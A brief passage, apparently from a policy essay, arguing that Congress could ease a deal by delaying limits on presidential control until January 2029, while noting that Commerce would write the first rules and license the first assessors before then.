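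Congress could make a deal easier to reach by delaying the limits on presidential control until 20 January 2029, when Trump's term ends. Trump would give up little, and neither party could be sure whether the limits would first bind its own president or the other party's. But Commerce would write the first rules, and license or refuse the first assessors, before the limits applied.
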